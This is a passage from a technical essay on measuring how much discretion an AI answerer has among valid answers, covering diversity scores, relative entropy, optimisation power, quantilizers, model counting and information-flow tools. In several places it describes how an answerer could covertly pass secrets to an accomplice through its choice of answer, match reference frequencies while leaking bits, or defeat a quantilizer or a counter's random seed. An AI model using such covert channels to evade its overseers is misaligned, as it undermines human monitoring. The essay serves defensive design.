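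The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced for machine learning in 2022, puts the similarities into a matrix, divides it by the number of answers and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. Raising 2 to the power of this entropy gives the effective number of answers. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A third approach uses the determinant of a matrix, which is close to zero when the answers are nearly the same. For the two-answer similarity matrix, it is 1 − s².

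The table applies all three to two equally likely answers. The middle rows use the average similarities that Hoche and colleagues measured.

| Similarity | Leinster and Cobbold | Vendi score | log₂ of determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 answers, 1 bit | 2 answers, 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.29 (same fact, entailment model) | 1.55 answers, 0.63 bits | 1.92 answers, 0.94 bits | −0.13 |
| 0.91 (contradictory facts, embeddings) | 1.05 answers, 0.07 bits | 1.20 answers, 0.26 bits | −2.54 |
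| 1 | 1 answer, 0 bits | 1 answer, 0 bits | No finite value |

The formulas are only as good as the similarities they take as input, which is why two answers that state the same fact come out as more diverse than two that contradict each other. The two effective numbers also differ between the extremes, and the mathematics doesn't show which one is right.

Better similarity scores wouldn't turn these figures into safety limits. An accomplice who can tell two sentences apart receives a full bit from the choice between them, even if their similarity is 0.91 and the effective number gives 0.07 bits. Software also can't enforce a graded count the way it can enforce merging, because two answers that are 91% similar have no standard form that could replace both. Graded measures are better suited to describing how varied a system's answers tend to be.

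### Ranking questions by openness

Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, tested whether such measures can at least be used to tell which of two questions has more possible answers. They wrote 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt clearly allows more answers than the other. For example, "Name a land animal" has more right answers than "What is the fastest land animal?", and a prompt to choose from six colours has more than a prompt to choose from two.

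They sampled ten responses to each prompt and computed several measures from them. A measure scored a point whenever it gave the more open prompt the higher value, so random guessing would score about 50%. To save computation, they used five small models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Overlap in wording | EigenScore with separate embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
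| Llama-8B-Instruct | 54.6% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57.8% | 61.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.2% | 55.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 51.8% | 58.6% |

EigenScore is the logarithm of the determinant of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which measures how widely the ten responses spread in each direction. The version in the table uses embeddings from a separate model. It did best on the smallest of the five models, at about 75%, and averaged 65% across all five. Semantic entropy did little better than chance, and even a simple comparison of wording beat it on every model.

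These scores depend on both the measure and the model. If a model picks cyan every time, whether it has two colours to choose from or six, an accurate measure of its behaviour will show no difference and be marked wrong. Yu and colleagues assume that such mismatches are small enough for the comparison to be informative, but they also report that Qwen3-8B did worse than Qwen3-0.6B on every measure. The number of samples may also matter, because "Write an email" and "Write an email to Dan" could each produce ten emails with ten different meanings, and the version of semantic entropy that uses shares would then give both 3.32 bits.

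Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a measure gives a number of bits, because adding 100 to all its values, or multiplying them all by seven, leaves the order of the prompts and therefore the score unchanged. EigenScore also depends on the scale of the embeddings, so doubling all their coordinates would raise it without changing any response. Yu and colleagues describe the version in the table as a differential entropy, and like the differential entropy of the plate thicknesses, it has no fixed zero. A designer could try to calibrate it on prompts with known counts, such as 1 bit for two colours and 2.58 bits for six, but there is no reason to expect the same scale to fit poems.

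### Counting useful differences

NoveltyBench, a benchmark that Yiming Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, comes closer to a real count. It treats two responses as different, roughly, if a user who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other. The benchmark has four kinds of prompt, and *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gives an example of each: "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die" (randomness), "List a capital city in Africa" (facts), "Tell me a riddle" (creative writing) and "What's the best car to get in 2023?" (opinion). *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) follows the usual procedure of taking ten samples for each prompt. One of the benchmark's measures, Distinct-k, is the number of different responses among k samples.

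If ten samples contain four different responses and all of them are valid, the answerer has at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits of discretion. Ten samples can never show more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, though, so they can't show all 4.32 bits that the 20-sided die allows.

Distinct-k also changes with a system's habits, even when the set of valid answers stays the same. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) describes a way of varying a model's context that raised the Distinct score of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by 28%, a gain of log₂ 1.28 = 0.36 bits in observed variety. Stronger models tend to show slightly less variety. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* reports a correlation of −0.32 between NoveltyBench scores and results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A less varied system can therefore be more capable, but that is a poor reason to trust it with more freedom.

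*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out that the benchmark's prompts are deliberately simple and often produce short responses with little room for variation. Whether a user would benefit from a second answer is also the wrong test for some purposes. Someone who has read "200 people will be saved" gains nothing from also reading "400 people will die", but which of the two they read could decide which programme they pick.

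Newer measures have moved away from counting meanings. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) calculates an effective number of complete texts from the total entropy of a model's output, including its length. If every reply had 100 words and each word was an even choice between two options, the effective number would be 2¹⁰⁰, whether or not those choices changed the meaning. In *AlienBench* (2026), models describe alien creatures, and three judges score how far the descriptions depart from life on Earth. All ten models scored above the average for a sample of people. But a model could score well by describing the same bizarre creature every time, so the scores don't show how many different answers a model can give.

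## Measuring choice against a reference distribution

The methods so far make the number of valid answers finite and then count them. A designer can instead leave the valid set as it is, fix a reference distribution over it, and measure how far the answerer's choices depart from that distribution. Call the reference distribution Q and the distribution of the answerer's choices P. The standard measure of the departure is relative entropy, which many papers call Kullback–Leibler divergence:

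D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), with one term for each answer x.

It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise.

For the request to name a prime factor of 2,310, the reference distribution Q from the opening section assigns probability 1/2 to 2, 1/4 to 3, 1/8 to 5, and 1/16 each to 7 and 11. The surprisals under Q are therefore 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 bits, which average 2.8 bits if the answerer gives all five factors equally often. Subtracting the entropy of the answerer's choices, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, leaves a relative entropy of 0.48 bits. The relative entropy is 1 bit for an answerer that always replies 2 and 4 bits for one that always replies 11.

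Like surprisal, these figures don't measure how much a reader learns. If Q makes all n answers equally likely, relative entropy is log₂ n minus the entropy of P, so it is largest when the answerer always gives the same answer and so tells the reader nothing.

Relative entropy limits how much information an answerer can convey if the designer measures it separately for each thing the answerer might know. Suppose the answerer knows a secret bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and replies 7 for 0 and 11 for 1. Q gives each of these replies a probability of 1/16, so the answerer departs from Q by 4 bits in either case. Half of its replies are 7 and half are 11, and this mixture departs from Q by log₂((1/2)/(1/16)) = 3 bits. The remaining 1 bit is the information that the reply conveys. In general, the average departure equals the information conveyed plus the departure of the mixture.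 The mixture's departure can't be negative, so the information can't exceed the average departure.

Comparing only the answerer's overall answer frequencies with Q can miss information leaked by its choices. For example, a question might have two valid answers, each with probability 1/2 under Q, and the answerer might choose between them to report a secret fair coin toss. Every reply then reveals the toss, but the overall frequencies match Q, so their relative entropy to Q is 0 bits.

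### Changing the units or the cells

For real-valued answers, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Suppose Q is uniform over plate thicknesses from 10 to 20 mm, and the answerer picks uniformly between 14 and 15 mm. Its density there is 1 per millimetre, compared with 0.1 under Q, so the departure is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. In metres the densities are 1,000 and 100, but their ratio is still 10. Differential entropy uses only the answerer's density, so its value changes with the units.

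The ratio also stays the same under a nonlinear change of scale, such as from thickness to its cube, because both densities change by the same factor at each point. This holds only if the designer converts Q along with P. If the designer instead chooses a new reference distribution that is uniform in the cube of the thickness, the range from 14 to 15 mm has a probability of (15³ − 14³)/(20³ − 10³) = 631/7,000, and the departure becomes 3.47 bits.

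Unlike capacity, relative entropy doesn't grow without limit as the rounding gets finer. In the table, the answerer still picks uniformly between 14 and 15 mm.

| Cell width | Capacity | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 mm | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 1 mm | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 0.1 mm | 6.64 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 0.01 mm | 9.97 bits | 3.32 bits |

This is an instance of the Gelfand–Yaglom–Perez theorem, which says that D(P‖Q) is the supremum of the values from all finite partitions, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Merging two cells never raises the value, so no partition gives more than D(P‖Q). Partitions that group the answers into narrow bands by the ratio of the two densities come close to D(P‖Q), because the ratio hardly varies within a band and the grouping loses almost nothing. *On a Gel'fand-Yaglom-Peres theorem for f-divergences*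 (2009) extends the theorem to a broad family of similar measures.

Any single partition gives a lower bound, so coarse cells can understate the departure, as the 1 bit in the first row does. The supremum can also be infinite. If the answerer always gives exactly 14.3 mm, the relative entropy for cells of width δ is log₂(10/δ), which grows without limit as the cells shrink. The supremum is finite only when the answerer leaves the later digits nearly as random as they are under Q.

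### Jaynes's correction to differential entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes repaired differential entropy in the same way. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from a finite set of N points and lets the points become denser. Let m(x) be the share of the points per unit of length around x. For an answerer that chooses among the points with density p, the ordinary entropy is approximately

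H ≈ log₂ N − ∫ p(x) log₂(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

The integral is the relative entropy of p from m. Jaynes dropped log₂ N, which grows without limit, and defined the entropy of a continuous quantity as the negative of the integral. The function m is called the invariant measure, and the corrected formula is called the limiting density of discrete points.

The double-precision numbers show why m matters. There are 2⁵² of them from 10 up to 20 mm, and they are twice as dense below 16 mm as above it. The range from 14 to 15 mm contains an eighth of them, so an answerer that picks uniformly there has a relative entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits and an ordinary entropy of 52 − 3 = 49 bits. The range from 17 to 18 mm contains only a sixteenth, so the relative entropy there is 4 bits and the ordinary entropy is 48 bits. Differential entropy is 0 for both ranges, since each is 1 mm wide.

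### Separating meaning from wording

Relative entropy also shows how much of an answerer's departure lies in what it means and how much in how it phrases it. The probability of a text is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its wording given that meaning. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

departure over texts = departure over meanings + average departure over wordings within a meaning.

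The average uses the answerer's own probabilities for the meanings. Entropy follows the same rule.

Suppose a gardener asks which shrub to plant, and the checker's list of approved replies contains 1,000 wordings that recommend a rose, 1,000 that recommend lavender, 10 that recommend holly and 10 that recommend yew. A designer who wants a neutral reference distribution could make the 2,020 texts equally likely, or the four recommendations.

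| The answerer always recommends | Texts equally likely | Meanings equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rose, with a random wording | 1.01 bits | 2 bits |
| Rose, with one fixed wording | 10.98 bits | 11.97 bits |
| Holly, with a random wording | 7.66 bits | 2 bits |
| Holly, with one fixed wording | 10.98 bits | 5.32 bits |

Recommending holly takes log₂(2,020/10) = 7.66 bits if all texts are equally likely, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits if all meanings are equally likely. By the chain rule, specifying the exact wording adds log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits in either case.

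The second column is better for judging whether the answerer steers gardeners towards holly, because the 7.66 bits would rise to 8.24 if there were another 1,000 ways to recommend a rose, even though the gardener's options would be the same. But equal weights for meanings aren't neutral either. If the designer splits "rose" into "red rose" and "white rose", there are five meanings, and recommending holly counts as 2.32 bits.

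### Optimisation power

In AI safety, the best-known measure of this kind is optimisation power, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It applies to any optimiser, meaning anything that pushes the world towards outcomes it prefers. Optimisation power is minus the base-two logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that the optimiser ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The second-best outcome out of eight scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 19.9 bits.

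Counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many outcomes. Yudkowsky allows any measure of the size of a set of outcomes, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the optimiser did nothing or took some default action. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability, under that distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

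Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, higher is better, and the default distribution is uniform. Reaching 0.75 scores 2 bits, because the default does at least as well a quarter of the time. The score is finite even though the default probability of exactly 0.75 is zero, because it uses the probability of the whole range from 0.75 upwards. Only reaching exactly 1 gives an infinite score.

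The same calculation works for an answerer. If it prefers larger primes and replies 7, its score against the reference distribution above is −log₂(1/16 + 1/16) = 3 bits. The surprisal of 7 is 4 bits, because it depends only on the probability of 7 and not on the answerer's preference for 11.

A designer who doesn't know the answerer's preferences can't calculate this score. Inventing preferences afterwards makes the score meaningless, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted that sequence. Yudkowsky tests for this by checking whether describing what the mind wants, and how powerful it is, shortens the total description of what happens. For 30 random tosses it doesn't, because describing the wanted sequence takes about as long as listing the tosses.

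Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that "a million random tries" isn't rigorous until someone defines a random try. A default distribution solves this by defining a try as a draw from it. He also objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. In his view, an AI is nothing to fear if it finds a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

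Commenters replied that this gap comes from the problem itself. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That seems right, but it means a designer has to assess value separately. Another commenter pointed out that the score doesn't measure sophistication either. A random guess can be as likely to solve a subtraction as to find values that make a logical formula true, yet subtraction is trivial and nobody knows an efficient method for all such formulas.

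*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include value by using utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. One version measures every utility relative to the worst outcome, so adding a far worse outcome that can't happen changes its scores. The post ends without a satisfactory formula.

### Where the default comes from

If the score depends on counting outcomes, anyone can inflate it by splitting bad outcomes into many variants. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a "zillion" in which they break in different ways. Anything that prefers the first outcome then looks like a superb optimiser. The commenter suggests accounting for what would have happened anyway. The laws of physics would almost certainly have held, so an optimiser gets almost no bits for that outcome.

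A default distribution works here because splitting an outcome also splits its probability. Suppose a robot tidies a room, and the list of possible outcomes has one tidy state and 2,047 untidy ones. Counting outcomes gives the robot a score of log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. Dividing each untidy state in two raises that score to almost 12 bits. But if the default probability of a tidy room is 1/2,048, the score is 11 bits however many untidy states are listed.

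Another commenter objects that choosing the default distribution is "the entire problem". A sensible measure should reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but anyone who can say how likely a taco is in each place has already worked out most of what the measure was supposed to show. A related objection is that probabilities describe an observer's beliefs, so a well-informed observer might find nothing surprising and see no optimisation anywhere.

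The reply uses the robot, whose 11 bits come from comparing a room that contains it with the same room without it. Learning more about the robot doesn't reduce that number, and becoming more certain that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy increases it. Someone who dislikes imagined alternatives can set up the same messy room twice, put the robot in only one, and record what happens.

This is a good reply for robots, because the room is still there without the robot. It is less useful for answerers, because without the answerer there is no answer, so the designer has to choose what to put in its place, which experiments can't settle.

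### Candidates for the reference distribution

One candidate reference distribution gives every answer class the same probability. It is easy to calculate and doesn't require anyone else's answers. But it inherits every weakness of the partition and gives a bizarre answer the same weight as an obvious one. It also doesn't exist when there are infinitely many classes, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity. The designer then has to use something like the length weights for programs and proofs.

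Human answers can also serve as the reference distribution. The designer asks many people the same question and uses the frequencies of their replies. A small departure from these frequencies means that the answerer chooses much as people do, which is a natural standard for advice. People informally judge machines in a similar way. Yudkowsky notes that solutions which seem obvious to us impress us little, even if a random search would almost never find them. However, collecting answers takes time, and the estimates for rare ones are inaccurate.

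A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not further trained to be a helpful assistant. Unlike a survey, it gives an explicit probability for any text. Developers already use relative entropy this way in reinforcement learning, where they often penalize a model for departing from the one they started with. The probabilities depend on the prompt, so the designer must fix the prompt as well as the model. If the answerer was trained from the same base model, P and Q may share a bias, which relative entropy can't detect.

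The choice of reference distribution can matter a lot even when there are only five valid answers. The reply 11 has a surprisal of 2.32 bits if all five prime factors are equally likely. Its surprisal is 4 bits under the distribution used above, which could have come from a survey of people, and would be 2 bits under a base model that gave 11 a probability of 1/4.

People and base models also make mistakes, so some of their probability falls outside the valid set. This matters because an answerer departs from Q simply by being right. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the relevant calculation: restricting Q to a set V, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, produces a departure of −log₂ Q(V). For an answerer that gives only valid answers, the chain rule then says

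D(P‖Q) = log₂(1/Q(V)) + D(P‖Q restricted to V).

If one person in 1,024 can solve a mathematics problem, every correct reply scores 10 bits for being correct, before counting any choice among correct replies. Those 10 bits reflect competence, and only the second term reflects discretion. A designer who used the total to measure steering would count a good mathematician's competence as part of it.

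### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a system whose design limits how far it can depart from Q. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2016 as an alternative to systems that always pick the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer ranks the possible answers by score, keeps the best ones until their total probability under Q reaches a chosen fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability under Q.

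With q = 1/8, each answer in the top eighth becomes eight times as likely as under Q, and every other answer gets probability zero. The departure is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whatever the scores are. This is the same calculation as for restricting Q to a set, where the set is the top eighth.

The main benefit is a limit on harms that the designer hasn't thought of. No answer becomes more than eight times as likely as under Q, so no kind of harm does either. If Q produces a dangerous answer once in a million replies, the quantilizer produces one at most eight times in a million. A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer has no such limit, and it gives a dangerous answer every time if that answer scores highest. The quantilizer also has the highest average score of any method that makes no answer more than eight times as likely as under Q.

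The guarantee depends on how rarely Q gives harmful answers. If Q gives them an eighth of the time, the quantilizer with q = 1/8 might give nothing else. This quantilizer also does poorly on hard questions. If only one answer in 1,024 under Q is correct, it is right just 8 times in 1,024, even when the scores put the correct answers first. Making it reliable requires q = 1/1,024, but then a rare harm could become 1,024 times as likely as under Q.

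The factors multiply over several questions, so ten independent replies at 3 bits each allow a total departure of 30 bits. A particular harmful combination of replies can then become 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely. The software, not the answerer, must also pick at random from the top eighth. If the answerer picks, it can choose the same member every time, and the limit of 3 bits no longer applies.

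### Average and worst-case departure

Relative entropy is an average, so it can hide a rare but extreme departure. The worst-case version uses the largest ratio instead:

worst-case departure = log₂ of the largest value of P(x)/Q(x).

Van Erven and Harremoës treat both the average (relative entropy) and the worst case as Rényi divergences, a family whose members differ in a number called the order. Relative entropy has order 1 and the worst case has infinite order. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so the worst-case figure is always at least as large as the average.

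Suppose an answerer follows Q 999 times in 1,000 and the remaining time gives one particular answer whose probability under Q is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its relative entropy is only about 0.09 bits, but its worst-case departure is about 90 bits, because an answer that should almost never occur under Q now appears once in a thousand replies.

Worst-case and average limits give very different protection against rare harms. If a harm occurs once in a million replies under Q, a worst-case departure of at most 3 bits keeps it to at most eight in a million. If only the average departure is at most 3 bits, an answerer can cause the harm in about 18.5% of its replies by following Q the rest of the time. A designer who worries about rare disasters therefore needs the worst-case limit, which training penalties based on relative entropy don't provide.

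For a quantilizer, the average and worst-case departures are the same, because every answer it can give has the same ratio. They differ for a simpler design in which software draws eight answers from Q and the answerer picks one. An answer can be picked only if it is among the eight, so its probability is at most eight times what it is under Q, and the worst-case departure is at most 3 bits. If the answerer always picks its favourite and Q spreads its probability over very many answers, the average departure is about 1.74 bits.

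### Answers with zero probability

If the answerer ever gives an answer whose probability under Q is zero, even once in a billion replies, both the average and the worst-case departure are infinite. An answer that Q allows but the answerer never gives doesn't cause this problem, because it adds nothing to the sum.

An infinite figure is sometimes a useful warning, but it may only reflect a small survey. If none of 100 people named 7 as a prime factor of 2,310, the survey would give 7 a frequency of zero, even though it is an ordinary answer.

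The usual remedy is to mix Q with a second distribution R that gives every permitted answer some probability. For example, the designer might use 99% Q and 1% R. This raises the surprisal of answers that people did give by at most log₂(1/0.99) = 0.014 bits, which hardly matters. An answer that nobody gave, with probability 2⁻²⁰ under R, has a surprisal of 20 + log₂ 100 = 26.6 bits. With 0.01% R instead of 1%, it would have 33.3 bits. The surprisal of answers nobody gave therefore depends on the percentage of R, which the designer should choose before seeing any replies.

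Alternatively, the software can block every answer with zero probability under Q. This keeps the departure finite when Q covers a finite list of answers, but it makes Q part of the checker, so a correct answer that nobody in the survey thought of would never reach the user.

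## Computing or estimating the number of classes

After defining the classes, a designer still has to count them. Software can list the 72 functions that return the index of a largest element, but it can't list 2¹⁰⁰ answers. The usual alternative is to write the checker's conditions as a logical formula and count the formula's solutions. Computer scientists call this model counting. (A "model" here is a solution and has nothing to do with language models.)

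*The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) gives an example formula with four yes-or-no variables, a, b, c and d. Nine of the 16 combinations satisfy the formula. If each solution is a valid answer and the recipient sees all four variables, the answerer has log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of discretion. If the recipient sees only a and b, solutions that differ only in c or d count as one. All four combinations of a and b occur among the nine solutions, so the answerer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of discretion.

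The second calculation, a projected count, counts answer classes directly. A projected count is the number of different values that chosen variables take across all solutions. The designer writes a formula for "the checker accepts answer x, and the software turns x into output y", then counts the different values of y. *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) names two tools, ExactMC and SharpSAT-TD, that can't do this and count only complete solutions. If x determines y, their result is the number of valid answers, which is still an upper limit on the number of classes.

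Counters can also weight each solution and add up the weights. If the weights are the solutions' probabilities under a reference distribution Q, the total is Q(V), the probability that an answer drawn from Q is valid. The previous section used this probability to separate competence from discretion.

### How hard exact counting is

A simple counter tries both values of each variable in turn. It can stop early when the formula is already true, because j unassigned variables contribute 2ʲ solutions. Better counters also split a formula into parts that share no variables and multiply the parts' counts, without listing every solution. For example, "a or b" has three solutions, so a formula that joins 50 such pairs with "and", all with different variables, has 3⁵⁰ solutions, or 79.2 bits.

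Many formulas don't split so neatly. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that model counting is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is trivial. Seinosuke Toda later showed that a single call to a perfect counter is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family that includes all the NP-complete problems (Meel, 2017, *Constrained Counting and Sampling*).

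A designer may only need to know whether the count stays below a limit. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, study how hard it is to decide whether a program reveals at most q bits. Even for programs without loops, this is about as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula. It becomes easier if q is a small fixed number and the measure depends only on the number of outputs. For example, to disprove a limit of 3 bits, a solver needs to find only nine answers that produce different outputs, but for 20 bits it would need more than a million.

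Exact counters can still solve many practical problems. In *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, Soos and Meel (2025) tested a new counter on 1,600 problems from past competitions. It solved 1,121 of them within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier method.

### Halving the solutions at random

An approximate counter uses random parity constraints to shrink the set of solutions by a known factor, counts the solutions that remain, and multiplies that count by the factor. Each constraint applies to a random subset of the yes-or-no variables and requires the number of true variables in it to be even, or requires it to be odd. The software includes each variable in the subset with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and chooses between even and odd with equal probability.

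Because of the last coin, each solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. Any two solutions also pass or fail independently of each other. They differ in at least one variable, and the coin for that variable determines whether their parities match. If there are N solutions, k constraints leave N/2ᵏ on average, and the variance is no larger than the average. So if m solutions remain, the estimate is

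N ≈ m × 2ᵏ.

For example, 7,498 beam designs have thicknesses in multiples of 0.1 mm that add up to exactly 45 mm. Seven constraints leave 7,498/128 ≈ 59 of them on average. If 61 remain, the estimate is 61 × 128 = 7,808 designs, or 12.93 bits, compared with the true 12.87.

Fixing seven variables at random values would be much less reliable. If the first variable were true in every valid answer, requiring it to be false would leave no answers to count.

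The idea goes back to a 1986 result by Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who used random parity constraints to isolate one solution. With eight solutions and four constraints, the chance that exactly one solution survives is at least 28%. A fast method for solving formulas with at most one solution would therefore give a fast randomised method for solving all formulas. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces today's approximate counters to this work.

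### How accurate the estimate is

The leading tool of this kind is ApproxMC. It adds just enough constraints for a solver to list all the remaining solutions. It repeats this with new constraints and takes the median of the estimates, so one bad estimate has little effect. In a sample run from its documentation, 48 solutions remained after one constraint, giving an estimate of 48 × 2 = 96, which matched the exact count.

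The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate c satisfies

N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N.

A common choice is ε = 0.8. The estimate can then be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8, or log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits, so a designer who needs an upper limit can add 0.85 bits to it. With ε = 0.1 the error is at most 0.14 bits, but the software may have to list about 1,300 solutions per round instead of about 70. The extra precision is rarely worthwhile when the question is whether an answerer has 20 bits of discretion or 200.

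PySAT's *ApproxMC model counter*, a Python interface to the tool, sets the failure probability δ to 0.2 by default, so the estimate may fall outside its guaranteed range up to one time in five. Lowering δ takes more rounds. Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, report that ApproxMC needed 21 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001. They observed that the median can be wrong in one direction only if at least half of the rounds are wrong in that direction. By rounding the result of each round, they obtained much tighter limits on the probability of each kind of error. Their version, now called ApproxMC6, needs only 5 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 19 for δ = 0.001.

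The guarantee also assumes that the constraints are random and the software has no bugs. PySAT uses the same random seed unless the user changes it, so if the answerer helped to write the formula, the designer should choose a new seed after the formula is written. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) produced a machine-checked proof of the guarantee and a program that verifies individual runs. The program fully certified 84.7% of the runs for which the counter had produced a certificate. They also found that ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, that some seeds could make it run forever, and that the solver it relies on had a bug.

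Approximate counting can handle many problems that exact methods can't. *CSB* (2026) describes a tool for counting solutions to formulas about numbers with a fixed number of bits. Of 661 problems, the tool could count solutions exactly for 418 and approximately for 640, while an earlier approximate tool could do so for 111.

### Real-valued constraints

For real-valued answers, a designer can estimate the number of rounding cells by dividing the volume of the valid region by the volume of one cell. The possible beam designs form a cube with sides of 10 mm. Requiring a total thickness of at least 45 mm leaves half of the cube, or 500 mm³. A cell 0.1 mm wide has a volume of 0.001 mm³, so the valid region contains about 500,000 cells, or 18.93 bits. The exact count in the section on rounding gave 18.91 bits.

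When the region has a complicated shape, software can draw random points from a surrounding box and count how many are valid. This works well in three dimensions but poorly in many dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a ball that touches every side of a cube fills about one 40-millionth of it, so random points almost never land inside the ball. Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan showed in 1991 that a random walk inside the region can estimate its volume efficiently if the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

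An estimate based on volume can be far below the number of cells a region touches, because the region may cut through many cells without filling them. The gap is extreme when a requirement is exact. For example, the designs that total exactly 45 mm have zero volume, although 7,498 of them lie on the grid.

Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, use random constraints to count the discrete outputs of formulas that also contain real numbers, which avoids computing volumes. Their tool, pact, counts an output once if at least one real-valued solution leads to it. This is the right count for an answerer that picks exact thicknesses when the recipient sees only rounded ones. The problems are hard, though, and pact finished 456 of 3,119, compared with 83 for the best earlier tool.

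### Measuring influence in real programs

Security researchers have used such counts to measure how much control an attacker has over a program, as in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009) by James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song. The paper starts from a technique that tracks data arriving over a network and raises an alarm if the data affects the address of the next instruction. Many of these alarms are false, because programs often use incoming data legitimately to choose among a few fixed addresses.

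Newsome, McCamant and Song measured influence as the logarithm of the number of values that the input could produce. A message that selects one of eight fixed addresses has 3 bits of influence, while one that lets an attacker completely overwrite a 32-bit address has 32 bits. They used solvers and model counters to compute exact values or narrow probabilistic bounds. In tests on network servers, including ones that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked, the method distinguished real attacks from false alarms. An answerer's choice among valid answers corresponds to the attacker's message.

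Heusser and Malacaria applied a related method to Linux code in 2010. To show that a program had at most N outputs, their solver had to analyse N + 1 copies of it together. Phan replaced this with a form of model counting that cut the analysis time for Linux programs from hours to seconds.

Large programs are still difficult to translate into formulas, so newer methods often run them instead. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) describes a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many varied inputs. It keeps the public part of the input fixed, varies the secret part and counts the different outputs. The logarithm of this count is a guaranteed lower bound on the program's capacity, because the fuzzer has observed every output it counts.

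Reaching b bits this way takes at least 2ᵇ runs, so NIFuzz has a second method for large leaks. It flips bits of the secret and checks which output bits flip with them. Blackwell and colleagues tested both methods on 14 programs with known leaks, running the fuzzer for 12 hours per test and repeating each test ten times. The table gives median results for five of the programs.

| Program | True capacity (bits) | Counting outputs | Flipping bits |
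|---|---|---|---|
| RDS (networking code) | 16 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Password checker | 16 | 5.0 | 1 |
| NetworkManager | 320 | 18.5 | 121.5 |
| Artificial test program | 17,768 | 15.1 | 17,768 |
| OpenSSL with the Heartbleed bug | over 500,000 | 16 | 443,960 |

The highest count in any run was 738,645 outputs, or 19.5 bits, for NetworkManager. Flipping bits works well when a program copies a secret directly to its output, but poorly when the program processes the secret first. It also guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. Blackwell and colleagues show a small program with five outputs for which the method finds only two bits, which can distinguish only four.

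A designer can test enforced merging the same way, by changing something in a valid answer that the software should remove, such as a comment or a late decimal digit, and comparing the delivered outputs. If the outputs differ, the merging has a leak. Finding no difference in a million attempts is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the software merges every class correctly.

### Estimating unseen classes from samples

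For free text, a designer may have only a sample of answers, with no formula or program to analyse. Suppose an answerer replies to the same question 100 times and the replies fall into 12 classes, of which five appear once and two appear twice. The answerer has at least log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits of discretion, but the five classes that appear only once suggest that more remain unseen.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest. A common solution is the Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984. If f₁ classes appear once and f₂ appear twice, then

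estimated number of classes = observed classes + f₁²/(2f₂).

Here it gives 12 + 25/4 = 18.25 classes, or 4.19 bits.

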